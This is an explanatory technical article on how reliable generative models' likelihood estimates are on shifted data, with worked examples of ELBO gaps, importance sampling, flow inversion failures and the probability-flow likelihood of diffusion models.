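# How reliable are likelihood estimates from generative models on data unlike their training data?

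## What a likelihood estimate says, and three ways it can mislead

A generative model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind, such as photographs, sentences, molecules or weather maps. Many of these models can also estimate how probable an existing input is under the learned distribution. People use these likelihood estimates to compare models, compress files, work out how rare an event is and, very often, detect outliers, which are individual inputs that do not come from the source of the training data.

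A likelihood estimate is normally given as a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability or probability density that the model assigns to the input. A model of fair coin flips assigns any particular sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1,024, so the log-likelihood is −6.93 nats (using natural logarithms) or −10 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Logarithms are needed in practice because the probability of a whole image can have thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

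In-distribution data comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Shifted data comes from a source that differs slightly or greatly from the training source, and likelihood estimates for it can be badly wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still describes unexpectedly high scores for unfamiliar inputs as common.

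### Density, probability and units

For text and other discrete data, the log-likelihood is the logarithm of an ordinary probability, so it is never above zero. For continuous measurements, any single exact value has probability zero, so the model returns a density, which is probability per unit of volume. A length that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 metres has a density of 10 per metre and a log-density of 2.3. Changing the unit to decimetres lowers the density to 1 and the log-density to 0, even though the length is the same.

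A region of high density can also contain very little probability. One example is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in one CIFAR-10 image. Its density is highest at the centre, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at an ordinary sample. But samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, because there is vastly more volume at that distance, and practically no samples fall within 50. The region where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set, and it need not contain the point of highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) made this point about generative models, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) repeats it as an inherent limitation of likelihoods.

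Each pixel value in a digital image is an integer from 0 to 255, but many models treat it as a continuous quantity. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high density by putting ever narrower spikes on the integers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual fix, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the average log-probability of the original integer images, even when the density is computed exactly.

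A marginal probability is the probability of part of an input, summed over all possible values of the rest. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024) illustrate this with four-bit strings in *Generative Marginalization Models*. The marginal probability that the first bit is 0 and the third is 1 is the sum of the probabilities of the four strings that fit. If 0010, 0011, 0110 and 0111 have probabilities 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, that sum is 0.40. The term also refers to the probability of a complete input, summed over all possible values of the model's hidden variables.

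Papers on images mostly report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values. Lower means more probable, and guessing uniformly among 256 pixel values gives 8 bits per dimension. One model that Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.48 on that dataset's test images, or about 10,700 bits for a whole image of 3,072 values. Subject to the caveat about added noise, the model could losslessly compress the images to that size on average. Dividing by 3,072 makes large gaps look small. *StAD* (2026), which presents a faster way to estimate the likelihoods of diffusion models, found that its average estimate on CIFAR-10 differed from a standard estimator's by about 0.02 bits per dimension. For a single image, a gap of that size is 61 bits, or a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸ in probability.

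The standard summary of outlier detection performance is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 3.2, 3.5 and 3.9 bits per dimension and two outliers score 3.7 and 4.4. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the score usually ranks outliers as less unusual than in-distribution inputs.

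### What each kind of model returns

The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models (2025)* sorts generative models by whether their likelihood is exact, approximate or unavailable. Generative adversarial networks belong to the last group because they learn only to produce samples. The table covers the model families in the other two groups.

| Model | Calculation | Kind of number | What separates it from the exact log-likelihood |
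|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Adds the log-probability of each value given the values before it | Exact | Rounding |
| Normalizing flow | Maps the input to simple noise by an invertible function, then adds the log-density of the noise and the log of the change in volume | Exact | Rounding and imperfect inversion |
| Variational autoencoder | Scores how well hidden variables reconstruct the input, minus a penalty | Lower bound, estimated from random draws | Poor guesses about the hidden variables; sampling noise |
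| Diffusion model, by its training bound | Adds up penalties over many levels of noise | Lower bound, estimated from random draws | Gap in the bound; sampling noise |
| Diffusion model, by its flow equation | Follows the input to pure noise and adds up the change in density on the way | Random estimate | Random probes; finite step size |
| Energy-based model | Reads off one network output | Unnormalised score | An unknown constant |
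| Network that predicts marginals | Reads off one network output | Learned approximation | Training error of either sign |

The bound for a variational autoencoder is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The model draws hidden variables z from a simple distribution and turns them into an input x. Its exact likelihood is a sum or integral over every possible z, which is too large to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore estimates a distribution over the z that are plausible for the given x. Writing m for the model, the ELBO is the average of log m(x given z) over the encoder's distribution, minus the divergence of that distribution from the simple one. The ELBO falls short of the exact log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the correct distribution of z for that x. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle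 physicists, warn that this gap can be large.

Sources disagree about whether diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, give exact likelihoods. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* groups them with models that give bounds or approximations, whereas Duarte and colleagues write that the flow equation allows an exact log-likelihood. Both descriptions are defensible because the equation is exact, but a program has to solve it in a finite number of steps. For large inputs, the program also usually replaces one term that takes a lot of computation with an average over random probes.

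An energy-based model returns an energy E(x), and its log-likelihood is −E(x) − log Z. The constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is usually too hard to compute. A user can still compare two inputs under one model, because Z cancels, but cannot compare one input under two models. Networks that predict marginals can instead give inconsistent probabilities. Liu and colleagues train theirs to make the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole, but only approximately, and only on inputs from a distribution that the user picks. Such a network might return 0.40 for the bit pattern above but 0.15 and 0.27 for the two cases that make it up, which sum to 0.42.

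### Kinds of shift

The mildest shift is drift, as when particle physicists train a model on simulated detector data, which never quite matches real data, and then apply it to real data. A stronger shift keeps the elements seen in training but changes the length or the conditions. For example, a language model fitted to single sentences may be given a whole chapter. In an experiment in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026), a climate emulator was given sea temperatures 2 °C above or below the recorded ones.

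Corrupted inputs differ from other unfamiliar data because the user wants to discard them. *Multi-layered maps of neuropil with segmentation-guided contrastive learning*, a study of brain tissue, distinguishes imaging artifacts and faulty cell outlines from biological structures that the training set lacked. A detector may flag all of these, but a biologist would discard the artifacts and examine the new structures more closely. The most extreme case is unrelated data, such as handwritten digits given to a model trained on images of clothing.

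How different inputs look from the training data is a fair first guide to how hard they are to detect. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROC separately for near and far test sets for this reason. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tested image classifiers on upside-down clothing, digits and pure noise, and the upside-down clothing was the hardest to detect. Song and colleagues caution that a shifted source can still produce many inputs that the training source might have produced, and no score could identify those inputs as outliers.

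### Estimator error, model error and question mismatch

Three faults can make a likelihood estimate misleading. Estimator error is the difference between the number returned and the model's exact log-likelihood. Model error is the difference between the model's log-likelihood and that of the true data source. Question mismatch occurs when even a correct density would not answer the user's question. Each fault can occur alone. A toy source that Song and colleagues use to illustrate model error can illustrate all three.

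An instrument gives readings near −1 half the time and near +1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. Readings near 0 almost never occur. The true log-density is 0.69 at +1 and −48.6 at 0.

A single bell curve fitted to these readings by maximum likelihood has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks where there is no data. Its log-density is −0.92 at 0 and −1.42 at +1. Both values are exact for this model, so the fault is entirely model error.

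Suppose a model matches the source perfectly, picking one of the two peaks at random and then drawing a reading around it. The program reports the ELBO, using an encoder that gives each peak a 50% chance whatever the reading. At 0 those chances are correct, so the ELBO equals the exact value of −48.6. At +1 the encoder still puts half its weight on the peak at −1, which is 20 standard deviations from the reading, and the ELBO falls to −98.6. The ELBO therefore ranks the near-impossible reading at 0 above the ordinary one at +1, even though the model has no error.

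Finally, even the perfect model's exact density can mislead when it is used to judge whether a reading is an outlier, because density depends on the scale on which readings are recorded. On the original scale, the density gives a sensible answer. But suppose the instrument's software stores each reading as a rank, the fraction of all readings that fall below it. A reading of 0 becomes 0.5 and a reading of +1 becomes 0.75. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct density is 1 everywhere and both readings have a log-density of 0. The density no longer separates the two readings, even though the ranks contain the same information and anyone who knows the source can convert them back.

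This construction comes from Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of scale divides the density at each point by the local stretching, so density falls where the new scale spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. They show that a suitable change of scale can give the points any ranking by density. They argue that using raw pixels, or features from another network, is just as much a choice of scale as storing readings as ranks, even if nobody does the latter, and that researchers rarely justify the scale they choose. Density could still work well on a scale chosen with knowledge of the likely outliers, but the argument rules out the idea that density by itself defines what an outlier is.

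In real cases, these faults occur together. For variational autoencoders, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* splits a bound on the total error into "modeling error" and "inference error", which correspond, on average over the data, to model error and estimator error. The sum has no term for question mismatch. A failed outlier test is therefore hard to interpret. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to badly fitted models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), which obtained good detection with a different test on the same kinds of model, argues that the failures are not clear evidence of a bad fit. The toy source shows that a wrong ranking alone cannot establish whether the model fits badly.

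### Why training gives no guarantee elsewhere

Suppose the training source has density p and the model has density m. Maximum-likelihood training raises the average of log m(x) over training examples. With unlimited data, that average equals −H(p) − KL(p‖m). H(p) is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable it is. KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source from the model, is the average of log p(x) − log m(x) over the source, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can raise the average only by shrinking the divergence.

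Every term in that average comes from the training source. Elsewhere, the only constraint is that the model's total probability must be one, which does not determine where the leftover probability goes. Theis and colleagues give the example of mixing an excellent model with a terrible one, so that 99% of samples come from the terrible one. The mixture's log-likelihood for any input is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below the excellent model's. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, whereas the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture would therefore score almost as well on held-out in-distribution data, even though it puts nearly all its probability on junk.

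In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) write the average score for a shifted source s in the same way, as −H(s) − KL(s‖m). Training doesn't optimize either term. Even a perfect model can score the shifted source higher than the training source if the shifted source is predictable enough. In the toy example, ordinary readings have an average log-density of 0.19 under the perfect model. If the instrument jams and returns only values within a few hundredths of +1, the average rises to 0.69.

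Manshausen and colleagues still prove a limited guarantee, that the expected absolute error in log-density is at most KL + √(2 KL), with KL(p‖m) in nats. In the proof, the average signed error over the source is KL itself, and taking absolute values adds twice the average amount by which the model overrates an input. Since log t never exceeds t − 1, this added term is at most twice the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that p and m give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at √(KL/2), so the added term is at most √(2 KL).

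For the single bell curve fitted to the two-peaked source, KL is 1.61 nats, so the bound is 3.4, and the true average error is about 1.7. The bound can be much larger for an image model. On CIFAR-10, a divergence of only 0.01 bits per dimension amounts to 21 nats per image and gives a bound of 28. Nobody can check such a figure directly because, as Song and colleagues point out, the entropy of the source is unknown and a test score gives only the sum of entropy and divergence. The bound also applies only to the model's exact log-density, so any estimator error is additional.

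The bound's main limit is that it applies only to the expected error, which is an average over inputs from the training source, weighted by how often the source produces them. At a reading of 0 the bell curve's error is 47.7 nats, fourteen times the bound, but fewer than one reading in three million falls between −0.5 and 0.5, so errors there hardly affect the average. A group of inputs that the source produces once in a million draws can have an average error a million times the bound without violating it. The bound places no limit on the error for inputs that the source never produces.

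## Checking the lower bound from a variational autoencoder

Estimator error is easiest to study in variational autoencoders, because there it has an exact formula. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the design. The model draws hidden variables z, also called latent variables, from a simple distribution called the prior, and a network called the decoder turns them into a distribution over inputs. The prior and the decoder together determine the model's density m(x). Changing the encoder changes only the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), so it alters the estimate of m(x) but not m(x) itself.

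### The formula for the gap

The posterior, m(z|x), is the correct distribution of z for a given x, and it follows from the prior and the decoder. The definition of conditional probability gives m(x) = m(x, z) / m(z|x) for every z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives

log m(x) = log [m(x, z) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / m(z|x)].

Now average both sides over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The left side does not contain z, so it stays as it is. The first term on the right becomes the ELBO, and the second becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

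log m(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ m(z|x)).

The ELBO never exceeds the exact log-likelihood, because the gap between them is a divergence, which is never negative. An estimate of the ELBO from random draws of z can exceed the exact log-likelihood by chance, though. The gap at each x depends on how well the encoder matches the posterior there, so a small average gap on ordinary test data does not guarantee a small gap on an unusual input.

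A model with one latent number and one measured value shows how this goes wrong. The prior is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and x given z is N(z, 1). Then m(x) is N(0, 2) and the posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). Suppose the encoder returns this posterior, except that its mean stops rising at 1.5. The encoder is correct for every x up to 3. Beyond that, the gap is the squared distance between the two means, (x/2 − 1.5)².

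| Input x | Exact log-likelihood (nats) | ELBO (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −8.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −13.5 | −17.5 | 4 |
| 9 | −21.5 | −30.5 | 9 |

At x = 9 the ELBO understates the model's density by a factor of about 8,100. Training would do little to correct this because inputs above 3 make up only 1.7% of the source, most of them barely above 3, and the error lowers the average ELBO over the source by 0.002 nats.

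### Approximation and amortisation

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separates the two main causes of the gap. Most encoders return a distribution with a simple shape, usually a Gaussian that treats the latent variables as independent, but the posterior may have a different shape. The approximation gap is what remains even with the best distribution of the shape the encoder allows. The amortisation gap is the further loss from having one network produce the distribution for every input in a single pass (amortisation), instead of optimising it separately for each input. In the Gaussian example, the posterior has a shape the encoder allows, so the whole gap is the amortisation gap.

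To measure the two parts, Cremer and colleagues optimised the mean and variance of q separately for each image and compared the result with the encoder's output. They had no exact log-likelihood, so they used the higher of two tight lower bounds. One came from annealed importance sampling, a slow method that does not use the encoder. For encoders that return independent bell curves, they found these average gaps in nats per image:

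| Training images | Approximation | Amortisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| CIFAR-10 reduced to 3 bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The last total is only about 0.025 bits per dimension, so it would hardly be noticeable in a published comparison of models. The gaps were also measured on training images, where the encoder should perform best.

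A weak encoder can push the ELBO much further below the log-likelihood. Cremer and colleagues took a decoder trained on MNIST, discarded its encoder and fitted a new one with no hidden layers. The model's log-likelihood was about −84.7 nats per image, but the ELBO was −129.8. Amortisation accounted for 43.2 nats of the difference and approximation for only 1.9. Giving the encoder a more flexible family of distributions cut the amortisation part to about 13 nats, mostly because the extra parameters also improved the encoder network itself. The decoder was the same in both runs, so the large change in the ELBO would have misled anyone using it to judge the decoder.

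The approximation part is often small because the decoder adapts to the encoder during training, so that the posteriors are ones the encoder can represent. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes this as a drawback, since the decoder adjusts to the encoder's limitations instead of forcing the encoder to improve. Training encourages this adaptation only on inputs from the training source. On shifted data, the posteriors may have shapes that the encoder can't represent well, and the approximation part may not be small.

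Two later papers add to the list of causes. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out an optimisation gap, the part due to an encoder that has not yet reached the best parameters its architecture allows. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, studied encoders that receive only part of the input. Time-series models often use such encoders, inferring the latent state at each moment from past observations alone. The encoder must then return the same distribution q for all inputs that share the part it receives, however large the network or flexible the shape of q. In the Gaussian example, an encoder that received none of x would do best by returning N(0, 1/2) every time. This would lower the bound by (x/2)² nats, which is half a nat on average over the source and 20 nats at x = 9.

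### Why the gap can widen under shift

The decoder defines a posterior for every possible input, including inputs that the source never produces. Training fits the encoder to that posterior only where there is training data. Elsewhere the encoder extrapolates and can be wrong, as the Gaussian encoder above is.

Encoders can fail even on new data from the same source as the training data. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps during training on 50,000 clothing images. The approximation gap was about the same for training and held-out images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A larger encoder reduced the gap on training images but generalised worse than one with a more flexible output distribution. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) offers a plausible reason why the encoder overfits more: it receives the same images in every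 pass through the training set, whereas the decoder receives newly drawn values of z each time. The paper adds that an overfitted encoder is often less smooth, so a small change to an image can greatly shift the image's latent distribution.

The most direct evidence for inputs from another source comes from *Likelihood Regret*, in which Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) held the decoder fixed, refitted the encoder to one image at a time and recorded how much the estimated log-likelihood rose. With a model trained on clothing, the rise was larger for a random handwritten digit than for a random clothing image in 99.9% of pairs. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it was larger for a random house-number image than for a random CIFAR-10 image in 88% of pairs. They use the rise as an outlier score, but it also measures amortisation error, which was therefore usually greater on the unfamiliar images. However,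 two pairs of image datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the encoder will happen to match the posterior well for some shifted inputs.

### Drawing more samples

The usual way to tighten the bound is to draw several values of z from the encoder, compute the weight m(x, z) / q(z|x) for each, and take the logarithm of the average weight. The average weight equals m(x) in expectation, but because the logarithm curves downwards, the resulting estimate of log m(x) is still too low on average. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) notes that this importance-weighted estimate is the ordinary ELBO estimate when there is one draw, and that it converges to the exact value as the number of draws grows.

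The number of draws needed depends on how far the encoder's distribution is from the posterior. At x = 9 in the Gaussian example, a typical draw is near z = 1.5, where the weight is e⁻⁹ times the exact m(x). The posterior is centred on 4.5, where the weight is e⁹, or about 8,100, times m(x). Because each draw near 4.5 has such a large weight, only about one in 8,100 needs to come from there for the average to be right. With fewer draws, the program usually gets none from that region, and the estimate is too low.

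The number of draws needed grows roughly as the exponential of KL(m(z|x) ‖ q(z|x)), because this divergence is the average of the log-weight minus log m(x) when z is drawn from the posterior. The ELBO gap is the reverse divergence, KL(q(z|x) ‖ m(z|x)), but both equal 9 in this example. The rule therefore gives e⁹, or about 8,100 draws, which is only an order of magnitude. At x = 9, a typical run with 100 draws gives about −24 nats, and one with 8,100 is still about 1 nat short of the exact value, −21.5. Half of m(x) comes from z above 4.5, and the encoder produces such a draw about once in 90,000 attempts.

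The same rule requires only about 55 draws at x = 7 and a single draw at x = 3. A number of draws large enough for the estimate to converge on ordinary test data can therefore be far too small for shifted data. If the estimate for a shifted input is still rising as the number of draws goes from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, it has not converged.

An estimate that has stopped rising may still be wrong. Suppose two widely separated values of z explain x equally well, and the encoder covers only one of them. The ELBO is too low by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Every draw gets about the same weight, and no practical number of draws will include one near the other value, so the estimate looks stable at half the correct density. Cremer and colleagues warn that the spread of the weights, a common check on accuracy, can mislead in such cases.

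One remedy is to draw from a wider distribution than the encoder returns. *Learning variational autoencoders via MCMC speed measures* (2023) does this by multiplying the encoder's variance by a constant. In the Gaussian example, doubling the standard deviation reduces the relevant divergence at x = 9 from 9 nats to 2.6, so the estimate needs about a dozen draws instead of thousands. But the same doubling adds 0.32 nats for every latent variable whose distribution was already correct. With 49 more such variables, the total would be about 18 nats, and the estimate would need tens of millions of draws. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* also warns that importance-weighted estimates scale badly with the number of latent variables.

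The estimate also still depends on both the model and the encoder. In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) include the encoder's parameters in their notation for the estimated probability to make this dependence explicit.

### Refitting the encoder

When the encoder is far off, refitting it is usually better than drawing more samples to compensate for its error. Refitting holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder to raise the ELBO on the new data. For a single input, adjusting the mean and variance of q directly is enough. In the Gaussian example, the ELBO at x = 9 is −21.5 − (4.5 − μ)², where μ is the encoder's mean. Ten gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from μ = 1.5, reduce the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood from 9 nats to 0.1.

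Refitting q to test data doesn't invalidate the test, as fitting to test data normally would, because m(x) depends only on the decoder and the prior, and refitting changes neither. Every choice of q gives a valid lower bound, so a higher ELBO is a tighter bound, provided that the program evaluates it with fresh random draws after the fitting. The starting point matters because optimisation can get stuck. Cremer and colleagues started each fit from the prior, whereas Xiao, Yan and Amit started from the encoder's output. Since both give valid bounds, a user can try both and keep the higher one.

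Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, used refitting to find out whether the encoder or the decoder had overfitted. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data and saved it at intervals. Its score on test images got worse during training. When they refitted the encoder of each saved model to the test images, most of the deterioration disappeared, so the decoder had overfitted only slightly. Without refitting, the worsening score could have been mistaken for an equally large decline in the quality of the model's density.

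Refitting takes time for every new input, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better encoder that works without it. After ordinary training, they froze the decoder and trained the encoder further on an equal mixture of training images and images generated by the model, which can supply as many as needed. On CIFAR-10 this improved the test score from 4.592 to 4.572 bits per dimension, or about 43 nats per image, without changing the model's density. In a compression test on MNIST, the improved encoder matched seven steps of refitting per image, and that refitting more than doubled the running time. For this kind of compression the ELBO determines the length of the compressed file, so a looser bound makes the file larger, whatever the exact log-likelihood.

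Xiao, Zenn and Bamler similarly report better inference on held-out data after training on images from a diffusion model. Both methods train the encoder on more inputs like the training data, so they should help less with inputs that neither the source nor the generator would produce. For those inputs, refitting to the shifted data is the safer check. The amortisation error was at least as large as the rise in the ELBO. If the original ELBOs of two sets of inputs differ by less than that rise, we cannot conclude from them which set has the higher likelihood under the model.

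Refitting can tighten a variational autoencoder's lower bound, but it cannot fix a poor decoder, and even a perfectly tight bound on a poor density describes the data source poorly. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, which describe data as combinations of a few items from a learned dictionary. These models do not estimate likelihoods, but they also have an encoder that handles every input in one pass, and it failed on combinations of items missing from the training data. Optimising separately for each input with the same dictionary did not solve the problem. Doing so with the correct dictionary recovered the right items almost perfectly, so the main fault was in the learned dictionary, which corresponds to the decoder.

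### When a looser bound detects outliers better

The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can only lower a score. If the gap is wider for shifted inputs than for in-distribution ones, it makes the shifted inputs rank as less probable, which helps outlier detection. A more accurate estimate would then remove this advantage.

The Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each input also contains fifty measurements drawn from N(0, 1), independently of z and of each other, and the model describes them perfectly. Ordinary inputs then have an average log-likelihood of −72.7 nats. An outlier might have x = 9 and exactly 0 for all fifty other values, as if most of the instrument had failed. Because 0 is the peak of each measurement's density, these fifty values contribute 25 nats more than fifty typical ones, which outweighs the penalty for x = 9. The outlier's exact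 log-likelihood is −67.5, higher than that of most ordinary inputs. Its ELBO is −76.5, lower than that of most ordinary inputs, because the encoder's error on x lowers the bound by 9 nats.

The AUROC for outliers of this kind is 0.78 with the ELBO and 0.15 with the exact log-likelihood. Refitting the encoder would eliminate the estimator error but turn a mediocre detector into one much worse than guessing. A lower AUROC after tightening a bound is therefore not evidence that the new estimates are less accurate, and good detection with an ELBO does not show that the model gives outliers a low density.

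On standard image tests, this accidental benefit can be far too small to matter. The CIFAR-10 model of Xiao, Yan and Amit averaged 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.63 on house numbers, so the house numbers scored higher by about 1,040 nats per image. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured on simplified CIFAR-10 images averaged 52 nats. The gap on house numbers would have to be about twenty times as large to reverse the ranking. The effect matters more when the exact scores of the two groups are within tens of nats of each other.

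The error can also make outliers harder to detect, as it did with the two-peaked instrument described earlier, where the encoder made its mistake on the ordinary reading. Anyone who uses an ELBO to detect outliers should test it with the same encoder and number of draws that the finished detector will use, and repeat the test whenever either changes, even if the decoder stays the same.

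## Checking the "exact" likelihoods of flows and diffusion models

Normalizing flows and the flow equation of a diffusion model need no encoder to compute likelihoods. Their estimator error comes entirely from evaluating exact formulas numerically.

### The change-of-variables formula

A flow is an invertible function F that turns an input x into a point z = F(x) with the same number of values. Training makes z look like a draw from a simple distribution with density p, usually a standard Gaussian. Take a tiny box around x with volume V. The function maps it to a tiny region around z with volume V·|det J(x)|. Here J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x, and its determinant measures the local change in volume. Because F is invertible, no other input lands in that region, so the box and the region hold the same probability:

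m(x) · V = p(F(x)) · V · |det J(x)|.

Cancelling V and taking logarithms gives

log m(x) = log p(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

For example, let F(x) = x/2 for a single measurement. At x = 2, the two terms are −1.42 and −0.69. Their sum, −2.11, is the log-density at 2 of a bell curve with standard deviation 2.

The determinant of a general network would take too long to compute, so designers build F from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. The affine coupling layer splits the input into two halves and copies the first half unchanged. A network computes scales and shifts from the first half, and the layer multiplies each value in the second half by a scale and adds a shift. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. To invert the layer, a program subtracts the shifts and divides by the scales.

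### Flows that fail to invert

Dividing by a small scale magnifies rounding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a stack of identical layers, each with scale 0.1 and shift 0.123456789. Suppose the value to be transformed is 1 for one input and 2 for another. Ten layers shrink the difference to 10⁻¹⁰, and both values end up near 0.137. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers there are about 10⁻⁸ apart, so although the ten layers are mathematically invertible, the program stores the same number for both inputs and cannot recover either.

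Maximum-likelihood training discourages stretching factors near zero because they sharply lower the log-determinant, but it does so only at the training inputs. At a shifted input, the network that computes the scales may return one close to zero. Behrmann and colleagues prove that for layers that only add a shift, the inverse's stretching stays below a fixed limit for every input. Affine layers have no such limit.

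The test for this failure is to compute F⁻¹(F(x)) and measure its distance from x. Behrmann and colleagues ran it on two flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, which uses affine layers, and Residual Flow, whose design limits how much F and F⁻¹ can stretch distances.

| Test images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
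| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |

Residual Flow never gave an infinite error. Its error on CIFAR-10 is larger than Glow's because it finds the inverse by repeated approximation. Each flow's error therefore has to be compared with its own error on in-distribution data. Glow reconstructs house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 photographs, so a failed inverse cannot explain the high likelihoods that such models give to house numbers.

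Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful where the inverse fails, because the change-of-variables formula, whose derivation assumes that no two inputs share an output, no longer applies. But a failed inverse does not show how far the computed log-likelihood is from that of the ideal function. In the ten-layer example, the forward pass is accurate and the computed log-determinant, −23.0, is correct. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding has affected the log-likelihood itself.

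A successful round trip on one input does not guarantee success on nearby inputs either. Behrmann and colleagues searched among the noisy copies of a training image that dequantisation (adding random noise to integer pixel values) can produce, and found copies that a flow trained on faces could not reconstruct. Because they were looking for failures, the result does not show how common failures are. Restricting an affine flow's scales to between 0.5 and 1 made it more stable without worsening its test score (3.50 bits per dimension against 3.51), although it still became unstable far from the data in a two-dimensional test.

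### The probability flow calculation

A diffusion model also defines a flow, with infinitely many thin layers. Its network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, at every noise level. Write f(x, t) for the systematic drift of the noising process at time t, g(t) for the strength of its noise and s(x, t) for the network's score. The probability flow equation,

dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t),

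moves inputs towards noise without any randomness. If the score is correct, it passes through the same sequence of distributions as the random process.

A small step of length h takes x to x + h·v(x, t). Its Jacobian is I + hA, where I is the identity matrix and A contains the partial derivatives of v. For small h the log-determinant is close to h times the trace of A, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is also known as the divergence of v. Adding up the steps turns the change-of-variables formula into

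log m(x) = log p(x at time T) + ∫ div v dt, with t running from 0 to T.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) uses this formula for images. A program carries it out as follows:

1. Add dequantisation noise if the input consists of integers, and start at a small positive time, such as 10⁻⁵.
2. Evaluate the velocity v and estimate its divergence at the current point.
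3. Move the point one step, and add the divergence times the step length to a running total.
4. Repeat until the point reaches the final noise level, then add the Gaussian log-density there to the total.

*Non-intrusive Speech Quality Assessment with Diffusion Models Trained on Clean Speech* (2024) applies the same procedure to audio, using one solver to update both the point and the total.

### Random probes

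For a CIFAR-10 image, A has 3,072 rows, and an exact trace takes 3,072 backward passes through the network. The Hutchinson estimator needs only one. It draws a probe e, a random vector whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes

eᵀAe = Σᵢ Aᵢᵢeᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Aᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ.

Every eᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is the trace. The products eᵢeⱼ with i ≠ j average zero, so the estimate is correct on average. If A is symmetric, each pair i < j contributes 2Aᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ, which has variance 4Aᵢⱼ². Different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Each pair covers two equal off-diagonal entries, so the total variance is twice the sum of all squared off-diagonal entries.

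For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has trace 5. The estimate is 7 when the probe's two signs agree and 3 when they differ, so its variance is 4, which matches the formula. With Gaussian probes, the diagonal entries also add variance, and the total here would be 30. In a learned network, A may not be symmetric, in which case the formula applies to the average of A and its transpose.

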